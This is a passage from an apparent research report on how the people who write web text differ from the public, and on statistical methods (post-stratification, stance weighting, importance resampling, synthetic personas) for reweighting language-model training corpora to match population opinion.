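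List experiments have cast less doubt on polls in Russia. Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues (2017), in *Is Putin's Popularity Real?*, estimated from list experiments in early 2015 that about 80% of Russians supported Vladimir Putin, within 10 points of the share who said so when asked directly. Their later list experiments, run between late 2020 and mid-2022, put his support 10 to 20 points below the direct polls. But when they tested the method with harmless statements, it also tended to give figures that were too low, perhaps because people lose count when a list gets longer. They concluded that Putin was probably about as popular as he appeared in the polls.

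The same fault could make the Chinese estimates too low. Carter and colleagues think their estimates are more likely to be too high, because some people may doubt that even a list hides their views. So there is good evidence that direct polls in China overstate support for the government, but the size of the overstatement is uncertain. A correction that works in one country or year may be wrong in another.

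List experiments are also too imprecise and too narrow to set targets for a whole corpus. A typical one with 2,000 respondents has a margin of error of around 8 percentage points either way, compared with about 2 for a direct question. Each experiment yields one percentage for one statement, while a developer would need the full range of answers to thousands of questions.

Direct polls may still be good enough for many of those questions. People in China have little reason to lie to a pollster about whether children should live with their parents after marriage, so a developer could match Chinese text to their answers with some confidence. Polls are least reliable on leaders, protest and disputed territory, the same topics on which governments work hardest to control the text.

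Even if everyone answered a poll honestly, some people would support a government because they have never been allowed to read the case against it. Their opinions would count in full toward the target, so a model that matched the target would pass the effects of censorship on to its users. Requiring a minimum amount of text for each serious view would at least keep the case against the government in the corpus. The developer might have to get that text from people who have left the country. It wouldn't be a representative sample of any population, but it could contain the arguments that the censors removed.

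## How the authors of web text differ from the public

Even where nobody censors the web, the people who write it can differ from the public. A person's views reach a training corpus only if that person is online and writes something, a crawler collects the page, and the developer's filters keep it. For a group *g*, the average number of pages per person in the corpus is

*t*<sub>g</sub> = *o*<sub>g</sub> × *n*<sub>g</sub> × *c*<sub>g</sub> × *f*<sub>g</sub>

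where *o*<sub>g</sub> is the share of the group that is online, *n*<sub>g</sub> is the number of pages each of those people writes, *c*<sub>g</sub> is the share of the pages that the crawler collects, and *f*<sub>g</sub> is the share of those that the filters keep. Here is an invented example with two groups.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share online | 95% | 75% | 1.27 |
| Pages written per person online | 10 | 4 | 2.5 |
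| Share crawled | 50% | 50% | 1 |
| Share kept by the filters | 60% | 50% | 1.2 |
| Pages in the corpus per person | 2.85 | 0.75 | 3.8 |

The gaps multiply, so a person in group 1 contributes 3.8 times as much text as a person in group 2. If the groups are the same size, group 1 supplies 79% of the text.

Uneven authorship changes the balance of opinion in a corpus only if the groups disagree. Suppose two groups each make up half the public, but group 1 writes 80% of the pages. If 40% of group 1 and 70% of group 2 support a policy, and each group's pages divide in the same way as its members, public support is 55% but support in the corpus is 46%. If support were 55% in both groups, the corpus would match the public on that question despite the uneven authorship. Evidence about who writes the web therefore shows where opinions might be skewed, but not by how much.

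### Who is online

According to ITU (2026), the United Nations agency for digital technology, 6.3 billion people use the internet, or 76% of the world's population. Pew Research Center's *Americans’ Use of Internet, Broadband in 2026* (2026) reports that 97% of US adults use it, based on a survey of 5,511 people who could answer online, by post or by phone. The first four rows below use ITU's figures and the last three use Pew's.

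| Groups compared | Shares online | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| High-income and low-income countries | 93% and 32% | 2.9 |
| Urban and rural residents | 82% and 63% | 1.3 |
| People aged 15–24 and everyone else | 86% and 74% | 1.2 |
| Men and women | 79% and 74% | 1.1 |
| US adults under 50 and those 65 or over | 99% and 89% | 1.1 |
| US college graduates and those with high school or less | 99% and 93% | 1.1 |
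| US households on $100,000 or more and under $30,000 | 99% and 91% | 1.1 |

The largest gap in internet use by far is between rich and poor countries. ITU's *Measuring digital development* (2025) puts the share of people online at 36% in Africa, 70% in the Arab States, 77% in Asia and the Pacific, and between 88% and 93% in Europe, the Americas and the former Soviet countries in the Commonwealth of Independent States. These figures are approximate. Between the 2025 and 2026 editions, the share for low-income countries rose from 23% to 32%, while the share for city residents fell from 85% to 82%. Few city residents can have stopped using the internet in a year, so part of the change is probably due to ITU revising its estimates.

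In the United States, internet access can no longer explain much of the difference between web authors and the public. But a crawl also contains old pages, written when gaps in access were wider. In 2010, 92% of American adults under 30 used the internet, compared with 43% of those aged 65 or over, according to Pew. Pages from that year that are still online came from a much younger population of internet users than pages written this year.

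### How much people write

Once nearly everyone is online, how much each person writes could matter more than who has access, as it does in the invented example. How much people write is much harder to measure, because nobody has a list of web authors to survey. Most of the evidence comes from individual sites, and much of it is old.

Many developers train on Wikipedia and also use it as a model of good writing for their filters. In 2008, UNU-MERIT, a research institute in the Netherlands, surveyed 43,793 people who said they contributed to the site, and 86% of them were men, according to the Wikipedia article *Wikipedia community*. *Editor Survey Report April 2011* (2011) found that 8.5% of editors were women and that the typical editor lived in the United States or Europe. Gururangan and colleagues cite research showing that editors are less likely to live in rural areas and that a fairly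 small number of people write most of the content. They also found that seven of the ten people English Wikipedia mentions most are US presidents and that the only woman among the ten is Queen Victoria.

The mix of editors may have changed since 2011, and recruitment can change it quickly. Wiki Education's *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing* (2026) reports that the organisation brings in about 19% of new active editors on English Wikipedia, so its choice of whom to train can noticeably affect who joins.

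In 2025, 20.4% of the people who answered the annual survey by Stack Overflow, a forum for programmers, were in the United States, 8.6% in Germany and 7.2% in India. India has more than four times as many people as the United States, so an American was about twelve times as likely to respond as an Indian. The people who answer the survey may differ from those who post on the forum.

Reddit has influenced training text mainly through the links its users post. To train GPT-2, OpenAI collected the pages that Reddit users had linked to in posts with at least three upvotes. Gururangan and colleagues give figures from 2016 showing that 71% of Reddit users were men and 59% were aged 18 to 29. But these users mostly linked to pages written by other people, who may have differed from them in age, country and occupation. In OpenWebText, a public imitation of OpenAI's collection, the three largest sources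 are the BBC, the *Guardian* and the *Washington Post*, and the ten largest sites supply about 11% of the documents.

Journalists also differ from the public. Racial minorities were 37% of the US population in 2018 but 17% of newsroom staff, according to figures that Gururangan and colleagues cite.

They also found that 1% of the 311,000 web domains in OpenWebText supply 75% of its documents. This doesn't show that a few people wrote most of the text, because the BBC employs many writers and a single blogging platform can host thousands of unrelated authors.

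### What the crawler misses

A crawler such as Common Crawl's collects public web pages. It generally can't reach private messages, closed groups or pages that require a login, and many news publishers now block it. The corpus therefore contains far more political writing from people who blog about politics than from people who argue about it mainly in a family chat group.

This selection is hard to measure because researchers who study a crawl see only the pages it collected. The invented example assumed that the crawler collects half of each group's pages. If group 2 does more of its writing in private and the crawler collects only a quarter of its pages, the gap between the groups doubles from 3.8 to 7.6.

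### Who runs the websites

Stoltz, Taylor and Kumar (2026), in *Selecting Language Models for Social Science*, credit the text used to train language models partly to the many people who wrote blog posts, commented on social media or updated Wikipedia. But Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024), in *AboutMe*, found that of 10.3 million English-language websites, about 7.7 million belonged to organisations and 2.6 million to individuals. The websites came from Common Crawl, and each had a page describing its creator, such as "about us" or "bio". The researchers told organisations from individuals by the web address where it was clear, and trained a classifier for the rest on features such as how often "I" or "we" appeared on the page.

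The researchers identified a country for 63.2% of the websites by using the places mentioned on their pages. They could have identified a country for only about 10% from web addresses alone. The United States and the United Kingdom accounted for most of the sites, followed by India, Canada and Australia. A hand check of 200 pages suggested the country labels were right about 91% of the time.

Among individuals, 77.7% described themselves with at least one role, such as "photographer" or "mother". More than half of those people had a role in the arts, design, entertainment, sport or the media. Therapists, pastors, engineers and teachers were also common. Many of these people need a website to find clients or an audience, whereas a warehouse worker usually doesn't. The sample is therefore skewed by occupation before any filtering.

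These figures count each website once, so a newspaper with 100,000 articles counts as much as a florist with five pages. The researchers left out sites with no self-description, and they did not try to identify anyone's race or gender, which few people state in these descriptions.

Organisations write a large share of web text, which makes it hard to match a corpus to a poll. A florist's opening hours express no opinion, so they don't affect the match. But a landlords' association might publish 50 pages against rent control, and polls of adults don't include associations. A developer could count the pages as the work of one author, count them as the views of the association's members, or exclude them as advertising. If the association has 20,000 members, the second option gives the pages 20,000 times as much weight as the first.

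### Which pages the filters remove

Lucy and colleagues also tested ten filters on one page from each website. Developers of models such as GPT-3 and LLaMA had used filters like these. Six judged quality, and four judged whether a page was in English. Five of the quality filters gave higher scores to pages that resembled some collection of good text. The sixth, from the Google DeepMind model Gopher, was a set of rules about length, repetition and symbols.

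The researchers compared the scoring filters in two cases, one where a developer keeps only the top-scoring tenth of pages and one where the developer removes only the bottom tenth. A typical page has a 10% chance of being kept in the first case and a 10% chance of being removed in the second. The table shows whose pages did best and worst.

| What the filter looks for | Most often in the top tenth | Most often in the bottom tenth |
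|---|---|---|
| Resemblance to Wikipedia, books and pages linked from Reddit | Correspondents, 38% | Home inspectors, 33% |
| Resemblance to pages linked from Reddit | Game developers, 43% | Home inspectors, 31% |
| Resemblance to pages that Wikipedia cites | Correspondents, 32% | Quilters, 25% |
| Resemblance to Wikipedia (classifier) | Laureates, 35% | Wedding planners, 21% |
| Resemblance to Wikipedia (word prediction) | Law clerks, 30% | Jewellery designers, 17% |
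| English, according to fastText | Christians, 32% | Lighting designers, 19% |
| English, according to CLD3 | Counsellors, 30% | Lighting designers, 24% |

The other two English filters, CLD2 and langdetect, gave nearly all pages similar scores, so they distinguished less between occupations. Gopher's rules removed 16% of counsellors' pages and 42% of jewellery designers'. The product pages that did badly often contained little text except names and specifications, because the main content was in the pictures.

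These preferences are mostly about subject matter. A filter that learns from pages popular on Reddit favours software and news, which are the subjects game developers and correspondents write about. Pages by people in less prestigious occupations got lower quality scores on average, but the relationship was weak. The filters also slightly favoured individuals' pages over organisations', which surprised the researchers. For example, Gopher's rules removed 25.9% of individuals' pages and 28.3% of organisations'.

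Gopher's rules removed 26% of pages from North America and northern Europe, 30% from southern Asia and 31% from eastern Asia. These differences are fairly small, as a North American page was only 1.07 times as likely to be kept as an eastern Asian one. CLD2 was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page from eastern Asia as one from northern Europe, but this affected few pages, since CLD2 removed only about 5% of them overall.

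The English filters gave Asian pages the lowest scores even when Lucy and colleagues compared pages on the same topics. Sometimes the filters misclassified the names of people, places or products as another language. Other pages did mix languages, such as a Hong Kong business's page that repeats its text in Chinese. The researchers found no significant relationship between a country's scores and its GDP.

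They tested each filter separately, but developers use several in a row. Five independent filters that each favoured one region by a ratio of 1.07 would together favour it by about 1.4. Real filters overlap, so the combined effect is probably smaller, though it could be larger if a developer keeps only a small fraction of the web.

### School newspapers and local wealth

Lucy and colleagues knew what people did for a living but not how rich or well educated their neighbourhoods were. Gururangan and colleagues had addresses for the school newspapers they studied, so they could look up this information. They scored 910,000 articles from 1,410 American high schools with their copy of GPT-3's filter. For 968 of the schools, they then compared the average score with census and school data.

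Each local factor made only a modest difference. Any one of the following went with a rise of about 1 percentage point in the average quality score, with the other factors held constant:

- an urban share of the county's population that is 14 points higher
- a share of adults with degrees that is 17 points higher
- home values that are twice as high
- a school that is four times as large

Taken together, the researchers' estimates imply a gap of about 11 points between a school in an entirely urban county where 60% of adults have degrees and a school in an entirely rural county where 20% do and homes cost a quarter as much.

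Together, the local factors explained only 14% of the variation between schools. The schools were also not a random sample, since they all used the same website template. So the study is good evidence that the filter favours privileged areas, but poor evidence that it excludes everyone else. It also can't show anything about age, because nearly all the authors were teenagers.

### African American Language

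In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) found a much larger skew by studying a variety of English instead of a place. African American Language has its own grammar, in which "he be driving" means that he drives regularly. Many but not all Black Americans use it, as do some other people. The researchers ran a classifier over 12 public training corpora to find documents that were most likely written in this variety.

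| Corpus | Share of documents in African American Language |
|---|---|
| RedPajama-v2 | 0.18% |
| Dolma | 0.12% |
| C4 before its list of banned words | 0.11% |
| C4 | 0.07% |
| FineWeb | 0.03% |
| DCLM-Baseline | 0.01% |
| RedPajama | 0.007% |
| FineWeb-Edu | 0.0009% |

Even the highest figure is less than one document in 500. The two rows for C4, a corpus that Google released, show the effect of one crude filter, a list of banned words that removed about 8% of all documents but 37% of those in African American Language. Newer filters may reduce the share of such documents even more. FineWeb-Edu consists of the FineWeb pages that a classifier rated as educational, and its share is about a thirtieth of FineWeb's. Developers were still selecting text by educational scores in 2026, as the report on OPEN-1B shows.

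Deas and colleagues also tested 16 language, toxicity and quality filters, each on equal numbers of web pages in African American Language and in the English associated with white Americans. Thirteen of the 16 were more likely to remove the pages in African American Language. Most of the filters were less likely to remove transcripts of ordinary conversation than tweets or song lyrics, but few such transcripts are online. The researchers conclude that the choice of sources may matter more than the filters.

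The percentages in the table are rough. Three native speakers read 1,054 of the texts from C4 and its unfiltered version. Even among the texts that the classifier was at least 90% sure were in African American Language, they found features of the language in only 23%. Many of the others were lists of search terms or rappers' names. The readers thought that 51% of the C4 texts with features of African American Language were unlikely to be by a native speaker. Some of these texts came from companies imitating the language on social media.

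Because of these errors, the true shares could be even lower, although the classifier may also have missed some genuine documents. But the figures don't measure the share of text by Black authors. A Black columnist at the *Washington Post* usually writes in the newspaper's standard English, so the classifier would not count the column. The study shows that a way of speaking is nearly absent from the corpora, which could make a model worse at understanding people who use it, but it doesn't show how far the opinions of Black Americans are missing.

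### Young, educated and Western

People often describe the authors of the web as young, educated and Western, and the evidence for the three traits is uneven.

"Western" is the best-supported description of web authors. People in rich countries are far more likely to be online, Americans and Europeans dominated the site surveys, and there are more web pages in Swedish than in Hindi. The *AboutMe* figures are weaker evidence than they seem, because Lucy and colleagues only looked at pages in English. Even so, India came third in their data, ahead of Canada and Australia. Whether this skew is an error also depends on the reference population, since a developer has far too much American text to match the world but too much text from other countries to match US adults.

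Web authors are plausibly better educated than the public, but nobody has measured by how much across the web. In the United States, graduates are only slightly more likely than non-graduates to be online. The occupations in *AboutMe* suggest that many authors do professional or creative work, and the filters favour educated areas a little. But 45% of the Wikipedia contributors in the 2008 survey had finished only primary or secondary school, and many of them were probably still students, too young to have graduated from university.

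The evidence about age is the weakest. Half the people in that Wikipedia survey were 22 or younger, but that figure includes readers as well as contributors. Reddit's users also appear to be young, but the figures are ten years old and include users who may never post. News organisations and companies, which supply much of the text, don't state their writers' ages. Giving more weight to older people's text based on this evidence would be risky.

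Authors also age while their pages stay the same. Someone who was 20 when they argued about drug laws on a forum in 2008 is now 38 and may have changed their mind. If a developer used pages by people who are now 38 to represent today's 38-year-olds, the corpus would contain what this person thought at 20.

There is better evidence for adding "male" to the list than for including "young", at least for Wikipedia and Reddit. It is less clear whether men write more of the web as a whole, because neither site is typical and most sites belong to organisations.

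### Pages written by language models

Nearly all these studies describe a web that people wrote before chatbots were common. The crawls behind *AboutMe* ended in 2023, and the school articles in 2019. Text from language models now adds another group of documents to the corpus, and its opinions may not match anyone's. If *s* is the share of documents on a question that models wrote, *h* is the support for a policy in people's documents and *m* is the support in the models' documents, support in the corpus is

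(1 − *s*) × *h* + *s* × *m*

Suppose 60% of the documents written by people and 90% of those written by language models favour a policy. If models wrote 30% of the corpus, 69% of all its documents favour the policy. A developer who wants to remove the models' effect on this figure needs to know which documents models wrote.

It can be difficult to tell whether a person wrote a text, even by reading it. In the African American Language study, three readers who had studied linguistics rated whether each text seemed to have a human author. Their agreement was only moderate, at 0.58 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The texts were from before ChatGPT, when machine-made pages were often easy to spot. Many pages now are also written partly by a person and partly by a model, with one rewriting the other's draft.

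When a language model writes a web page, it is unclear who the author is. Suppose an estate agent asks a chatbot for a blog post against rent control, reads it and publishes it. The model wrote the sentences and probably chose the arguments, but the agent agrees with the post, so it is reasonable to treat the opinion as the agent's. If a company generates 10,000 posts to attract visitors from search engines and nobody reads them first, the posts don't express anyone's opinion. Giving every author the same total weight would limit how much these posts skew the training text, but only if the developer could tell that all 10,000 came from one company.

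Chatbots could also reduce the differences in how much people write. If everyone online in group 2 used a chatbot to publish ten pages instead of four, the gap between the two groups would fall from 3.8 to 1.5. But if the chatbot supplied the arguments, the extra pages might reflect little of what group 2 thinks.

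## How text can be reweighted to match a population

Pollsters rarely get a sample that looks like the public, so they adjust it. If too few older people answer a survey, the pollster gives each older respondent more weight. A developer could adjust a training corpus the same way, by giving more weight to text from people who write little. The arithmetic is simple, but the method depends on an assumption about people who write nothing, and it requires information about authors that web pages seldom contain.

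### Post-stratification

The standard method, post-stratification, divides people into groups and gives each member of group *g* the weight

*w*<sub>g</sub> = *P*<sub>g</sub> ÷ *S*<sub>g</sub>

where *P*<sub>g</sub> is the group's share of the population and *S*<sub>g</sub> is its share of the sample. Suppose people under 40 are half the population but write 80% of the documents about some policy.

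| | Under 40 | 40 and over |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the population | 50% | 50% |
| Share of the documents | 80% | 20% |
| Weight | 0.625 | 2.5 |
| Share of the group's documents in favour | 70% | 40% |

Without weights, 64% of the documents support the policy. With them, each age group supplies half of the total, and support falls to 55%.

The correction has a cost, because the result now depends heavily on a small number of documents by older authors. The survey statistician Leslie Kish measured this cost with the effective sample size,

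*n*<sub>eff</sub> = (Σ *wᵢ*)² ÷ Σ *wᵢ*²

For 1,000 documents, the weights in the example add up to 1,000 and their squares add up to 1,562.5, so Kish's formula gives an effective sample of 640 documents. The weighted estimate of support is about as precise as one from 640 equally weighted documents. (Support before weighting was also 64%, but that is a coincidence.) Kish's formula measures the precision of an average, so it is only a rough guide to what a language model loses. The loss may hardly matter on a topic with millions of documents, but if older people wrote only 30 of the documents on a topic, a few authors would represent half the country.

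Pollsters sometimes limit weights for this reason. Song and Hong's *Diagnosing the Demographic Distributions of LLM-Based Synthetic Persona Data* (2026) reports that the standards for South Korean election polls allow weights for sex, age and region only between 0.7 and 1.5. Both weights in the example fall outside that range.

The more serious problem is that the weighted figure is right only if older people who write about the policy have the same opinions as older people who don't. Suppose only 25% of all older people support it, and the younger authors are typical of their age group. True support is then 47.5%. Weighting has removed 9 of the 16.5 points of error, but the weighted corpus still shows majority support for a policy that most people oppose.

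Statisticians call the assumption that failed here ignorability. Using more groups makes ignorability more plausible but leaves fewer people in each group. *PoSSUM* (2025), a method for polling social media users with the help of language models, therefore uses multilevel regression, which estimates the opinions of nearly empty groups from similar groups before weighting them. The method still assumes ignorability, and selection effects probably remain, according to its description. Song and Hong cite a simulation of Korean election polls in which weighting by region, sex and age barely reduced the systematic bias.

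### Guessing who wrote the text

A developer would usually have to infer an author's age or income from the writing. In *Correcting Sociodemographic Selection Biases for Population Prediction from Social Media*, Giorgi, Lynn and colleagues (2021) tested how well weights work when they are based on such guesses. They collected tweets from 2009 to 2015 by 6.06 million people in 2,041 US counties. They used the words in those tweets to predict each county's death rates from heart disease and suicide, average life satisfaction, and share of adults in poor or fair health.

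The researchers first gave every user in a county equal influence, however much that person tweeted. They then estimated each user's age, gender, income and education from the language of their tweets, and weighted users to match the county's census figures. To check whether the weights helped, they compared predictions from the tweets with figures from official statistics and large surveys. The table gives the average correlation between the predictions and these figures, where 1 is a perfect correlation. Rows with two figures show the results for two ways of combining characteristics.

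| Characteristics used for weighting | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| None | 0.640 |
| Age | 0.487 |
| Gender | 0.641 |
| Income | 0.599 |
| Education | 0.648 |
| Age and gender | 0.514 or 0.473 |
| Income and education | 0.600 or 0.591 |
| All four | 0.627 or 0.541 |

Weighting by education improved the predictions slightly, but every combination of characteristics made them worse. The higher figure in each pair comes from multiplying the shares of separate groups, which assumes that characteristics such as age and income are unrelated. The lower figure comes from raking, which adjusts the weights to match the population on one characteristic at a time, and repeats until all of them match.

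Giorgi and colleagues trace the damage to two causes. First, their models tended to pull uncertain guesses towards the average of the people in their training data, which bunched the estimated ages together. The typical median was 22, whereas national surveys of Twitter users implied about 29. Too few users appeared to be old, and those few received very large weights. Second, some counties had only 100 users, too few to cover the 440 possible combinations of age, gender, income and education categories.

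Suppose 18% of a county's adults are over 65, but the model places only one of the county's 100 Twitter users in that group. That user gets a weight of 18 and supplies nearly a fifth of the county's weighted words. If the user is actually a 30-year-old who tweets about a grandmother's hip operation, the weighting makes the sample less representative.

The researchers tried three corrections, including estimator redistribution and adaptive binning. Estimator redistribution stretches the estimated ages and incomes until their national spread matches survey data on Twitter users. This raised the correlation for age weighting from 0.487 to 0.587, which was still worse than no weighting. Adaptive binning merges neighbouring groups, such as people aged 60–64 and those over 65, until each has a minimum number of users. With a minimum of 50, weighting by income reached a correlation of 0.674 and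 finally beat the unweighted predictions.

Informed smoothing adds *k* imaginary users to each county, in the proportions of the census. If *N*<sub>g</sub> is the number of real users in a group and *N* is the number in the county, the group's share of the sample becomes

(*N*<sub>g</sub> + *k* × *P*<sub>g</sub>) ÷ (*N* + *k*)

In the invented county, adding 10 imaginary users raises the over-65 share from 1% to about 2.5%, which lowers the weight of the only real user over 65 from 18 to 7. As the number of imaginary users, *k*, grows, every weight approaches 1, so the developer can use *k* to set the correction anywhere between full and none.

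Together, the three corrections raised the average correlation from 0.640 to 0.677. The largest gain was for life satisfaction, where the predictions explained 28.6% of the variation between counties, up from 18.7%. For heart disease, the share explained rose only from 56.3% to 58.8%. The researchers chose the settings that worked best on these same four measures, so the gains might be smaller elsewhere.

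Weighting users by income, or by income and education, worked best. Weighting by age never helped much, even though Twitter users were far younger than the public. A developer therefore can't assume that the most obvious demographic gap is the one to correct. Without the right answers to compare against, the developer would also find it hard to notice that a correction had made things worse.

### Survey weights in training

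The Twitter study used weights to improve predictions about counties. Eckman and colleagues used weights to train a language model, by copying labels from under-represented groups. In their simulation, half the population is less likely to call a tweet offensive (type A) and half is more likely (type B), but each tweet has six labels from type A and only three from type B. Post-stratification gives type A labels a weight of 0.75 and type B labels a weight of 1.5. Because copying requires whole numbers, the researchers multiplied both weights by 4/3 to get 1 and 2, then copied each type B label once.

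They trained RoBERTa, a small language model, on 2,000 of the tweets and compared its predicted probabilities with the share of people who had called each tweet offensive. With the unbalanced labels, the errors grew as the two types disagreed more. With the copied labels, the model did about as well as one trained on a balanced set, even when the types differed by up to 60 percentage points. Its accuracy at sorting tweets into offensive and inoffensive hardly changed in either case, so checking accuracy alone would not have revealed the problem or the repair.

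The results were less clear for hate speech, a label people applied only about 17% of the time. Copying labels helped on ambiguous tweets, but not consistently across all tweets.

This is encouraging for opinion matching, which also depends on getting the model's probabilities right. But the simulation made the task easier than it would be with web text. The researchers knew which type had given each label, the type explained all the systematic disagreement, and the type B people who labelled tweets resembled those who didn't. The researchers also point out that weighting reduces bias only if the characteristics used to set the weights are related to the labels.

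### Dropping, repeating or scaling

A developer can apply weights to a corpus in several ways. In the policy example, each document by an older author should count four times as much as one by a younger author. Suppose the corpus has 1,000 documents about the policy, 800 by younger authors and 200 by older ones.

| Method | Younger authors' documents used | Older authors' documents used | Documents processed | Different documents |
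|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drop | 200 of 800 | 200, once each | 400 | 400 |
| Repeat | 800, once each | 200, four times each | 1,600 | 1,000 |
| Scale the penalty | 800, at 0.625 | 200, at 2.5 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Dropping documents loses 600 of them and whatever else they contained. Repeating documents keeps everything but requires 60% more computing on this topic, and the model might start to memorise the older authors' pages instead of learning from them. Scaling avoids both dropping and repeating documents by multiplying the model's penalty for wrong predictions on each document by a weight, although a few heavily weighted pages can then have a large effect on each update.

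In theory, scaling shifts the target for frequency matching exactly as intended. Suppose a share *p* of the documents support the policy, with weight *w*<sub>1</sub>, and the rest oppose it, with weight *w*<sub>2</sub>. The model's average penalty is then smallest when it gives support the probability

*m* = *w*<sub>1</sub> × *p* ÷ (*w*<sub>1</sub> × *p* + *w*<sub>2</sub> × (1 − *p*))

This is the weighted corpus share from the target equation.

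Weighting documents by the author's age changes how much each age group counts, but not the mix of opinions within a group. It therefore changes the model's answers mainly when the prompt gives little clue to the author's age. If the wording of a prompt suggests that a young person is writing, a well-trained model should express support in 70% of its continuations, whatever weights the developer used. Someone who writes to a chatbot in the style of a 20-year-old could still get the views of 20-year-olds who post online.

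*Beyond Data Schedule* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that scaling the penalty can also give different results from changing the mix. When a developer adds more text of one kind, the model trains on more of it and that text also has more influence on each update. Scaling changes only the influence. The researchers trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on 30 billion tokens, with seven parts general knowledge to one part mathematics. Doubling the weight on mathematics, with the same text, raised the score on a mathematics test from 27.67 to 38.59 and on a general knowledge test from 31.40 to 32.27.

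They also built a rule, LARE, that sets the weights automatically during training. In a longer run of 240 billion tokens that included computer code, it raised scores on five tests by an average of 7.84 points. But the tests covered knowledge, mathematics and code, not opinions, and the rule isn't tied to any population. LARE gives less weight to the kinds of text that the model predicts badly. If a developer applied it to groups of authors, it might reduce the weight of a dialect with little text, whereas post-stratification would increase it. A developer who wanted to match a population would have to set the weights by hand and know which group each document belonged to.

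### Selecting text that resembles a sample

A developer who can't identify authors could instead collect a sample of text from the right population and look for more text like it. *Data Selection for Language Models via Importance Resampling* (Xie, Santurkar and colleagues, 2023) introduced a fast method for this, called DSIR, which requires only the sample and no labels for age or opinion.

DSIR counts the words and pairs of neighbouring words in the sample and in the raw corpus, sorting them into 10,000 buckets to save time. A document's weight is its estimated probability under the sample's word frequencies divided by its estimated probability under the raw corpus's. Each appearance of a word that is twice as common in the sample as in the raw corpus therefore doubles the document's weight. DSIR then draws documents at random without repeats, favouring those with higher weights. It selected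 100 million documents in 4.5 hours on a single machine with 96 processor cores.

The method works well for its original purpose. Selecting text that resembled the material in eight tests, such as biomedical papers or film reviews, gave an average score of 83.8, compared with 82.6 for randomly selected text and 83.5 for text that experts chose. Using the worst sample for each test lowered scores by 6% on average, and by 30% on a test about extremely partisan news.

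Opinions are harder to match because word counts capture only superficial overlap, as Xie and colleagues acknowledge. An essay arguing for a higher retirement age and one arguing against it both mention pensions, workers and life expectancy. They may differ mainly in where the word "not" appears, so DSIR would give them similar weights.

DSIR would also match the sample in ways the developer didn't intend. When the researchers used Wikipedia and books as the sample, DSIR chose noticeably more formal text and avoided computer code. Suppose a developer paid 10,000 people, chosen as carefully as the respondents to a good poll, to write a page each about politics. DSIR would favor casual, first-person pages on the subjects those people mentioned. It would discard reports and textbooks, including ones that agreed with most of the public. The developer could reduce this problem by using DSIR only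 on pages about one issue, but it would still select for style more than for opinion.

Xie and colleagues leave open what the right sample would be for a general model, but they suggest that DSIR could find more text on under-represented groups. That seems a better use for it than matching opinions, since a dialect or a community's usual subjects show up in word counts much more clearly than a position on taxes does. DSIR could add more of a group's language and still not correct the balance of its opinions.

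### Weighting by position instead of author

The most direct method is to weight documents by the positions they take, regardless of who wrote them. The developer needs a poll on each question and a stance classifier, which is a model that labels each document as supporting or opposing a position. The classifier will make some mistakes. Ceron and colleagues used GPT-5.4 mini to label training documents on eight policy issues, so labelling is feasible for a short list of questions.

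In the policy example, a poll would show that 47.5% of the public supports the policy, compared with 64% of the documents. Supporting documents would get a weight of 47.5 ÷ 64, or 0.74, and opposing ones a weight of 52.5 ÷ 36, or 1.46. Most of the weighted corpus would then oppose the policy, as most of the public does, which weighting by age couldn't achieve. The effective sample would also be larger, at 89% of the corpus instead of the 64% from weighting by age, because these weights are less extreme. But people under 40 would still account for 77% of the weighted text, so the opposing text would come mainly from younger people, who may oppose the policy for different reasons from older people.

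A developer could use age and position together if the poll reported opinions by age. Documents by older opponents would get a weight of 3.125 and those by older supporters 1.56, while documents by younger authors would keep their weight of 0.625. The weighted text would match the population in both age and overall support, with an effective sample of about 60%. The developer would have to know or guess every author's age, which carries the risks that the Twitter study found.

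Weighting documents by position also changes the style of the corpus. Suppose three quarters of the documents against the policy are forum posts, while three quarters of those in favour are newspaper articles. Reweighting raises the forums' share of the documents from 43% to 51%. The model may also learn to associate opposition to the policy with the style of a forum post. Matching the number of documents doesn't remove that association, so a user who writes in a formal style could still get an answer in favour.

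Matching gets harder as the number of questions grows. Twenty yes-or-no questions have more than a million possible combinations of answers, and no poll has enough respondents to measure how common each one is. Raking could match the poll results one question at a time, but only if the corpus contains suitable documents. If nearly everyone who writes in favour of lower taxes also writes against immigration, matching both polls could require very large weights on a few unusual authors. A developer could limit the weights, as Korean pollsters do, and accept a less exact match.

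Most pages in the corpus take no position on any of the twenty questions, so they can keep a weight of 1. But a long history of the pension system might end with one paragraph in favour of reform. If the classifier labels it as support, the developer reduces the weight of the whole history because of that paragraph. Splitting documents into passages and weighting each passage separately would reduce this problem, but it would require many more labels.

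### Generating text for an invented population

All these methods work poorly when a group has written very little. A developer could instead generate new text from a list of imaginary people with the same characteristics as the real population. *Nemotron-Personas-USA* (2025), from the chip company NVIDIA, contains six million short profiles of invented Americans, which the company aligned with census and labour statistics. NVIDIA invites developers to use them to build AI that "understands American culture and values".

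*NeMo Data Designer* (Greco, Mulepati and colleagues, 2026) describes how NVIDIA makes the personas. A statistical model draws characteristics such as age, sex, education and place of residence from census tables and keeps some of the relationships between them. The developers add a random personality based on five standard traits. A language model then turns these details into a profile, and a second step adds descriptions of the person in particular settings, such as work or sport. The developers found that a language model working without the census figures failed to reproduce even the country's spread of ages.

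By August 2026 the collection had ten regional datasets, covering places with about 2.4 billion people in total. Several developers have trained models with it. NVIDIA used the American personas for general conversation and safety data in one Nemotron 3 model, and to simulate users of software tools in another. The Allen Institute for AI used them to generate about 220,000 instructions for each training mixture of the Olmo 3 models that reason step by step.

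These uses of population statistics in training don't match a corpus to public opinion. The personas mostly add variety to the invented training requests, since a retired farmer and a young accountant will want different things from an assistant. Greco and colleagues also warn that sampling from statistics doesn't guarantee that the final dataset matches a real population. Developers usually discard generated text that fails a quality check, which can remove rare or dialect-specific cases and skew a balanced set.

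### Which Korea the personas match

Even the demographic match depends on which official figures a developer uses. Song and Hong examined NVIDIA's Korean dataset, which has one million records. They divided adults by sex, six age groups and 17 provinces, making 204 cells, and compared the share of records in each cell with its share of the population. Their measure, the total variation distance, is

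½ × Σ |*q*<sub>c</sub> − *p*<sub>c</sub>|

where *q*<sub>c</sub> is a cell's share of the dataset, *p*<sub>c</sub> is its share of the population and the sum runs over all cells. The result is the largest possible error in the size of any group made up of these cells.

| Official figures | Largest possible error (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Resident register, April 2026 | 1.81 |
| Resident register, January 2025 | 0.75 |
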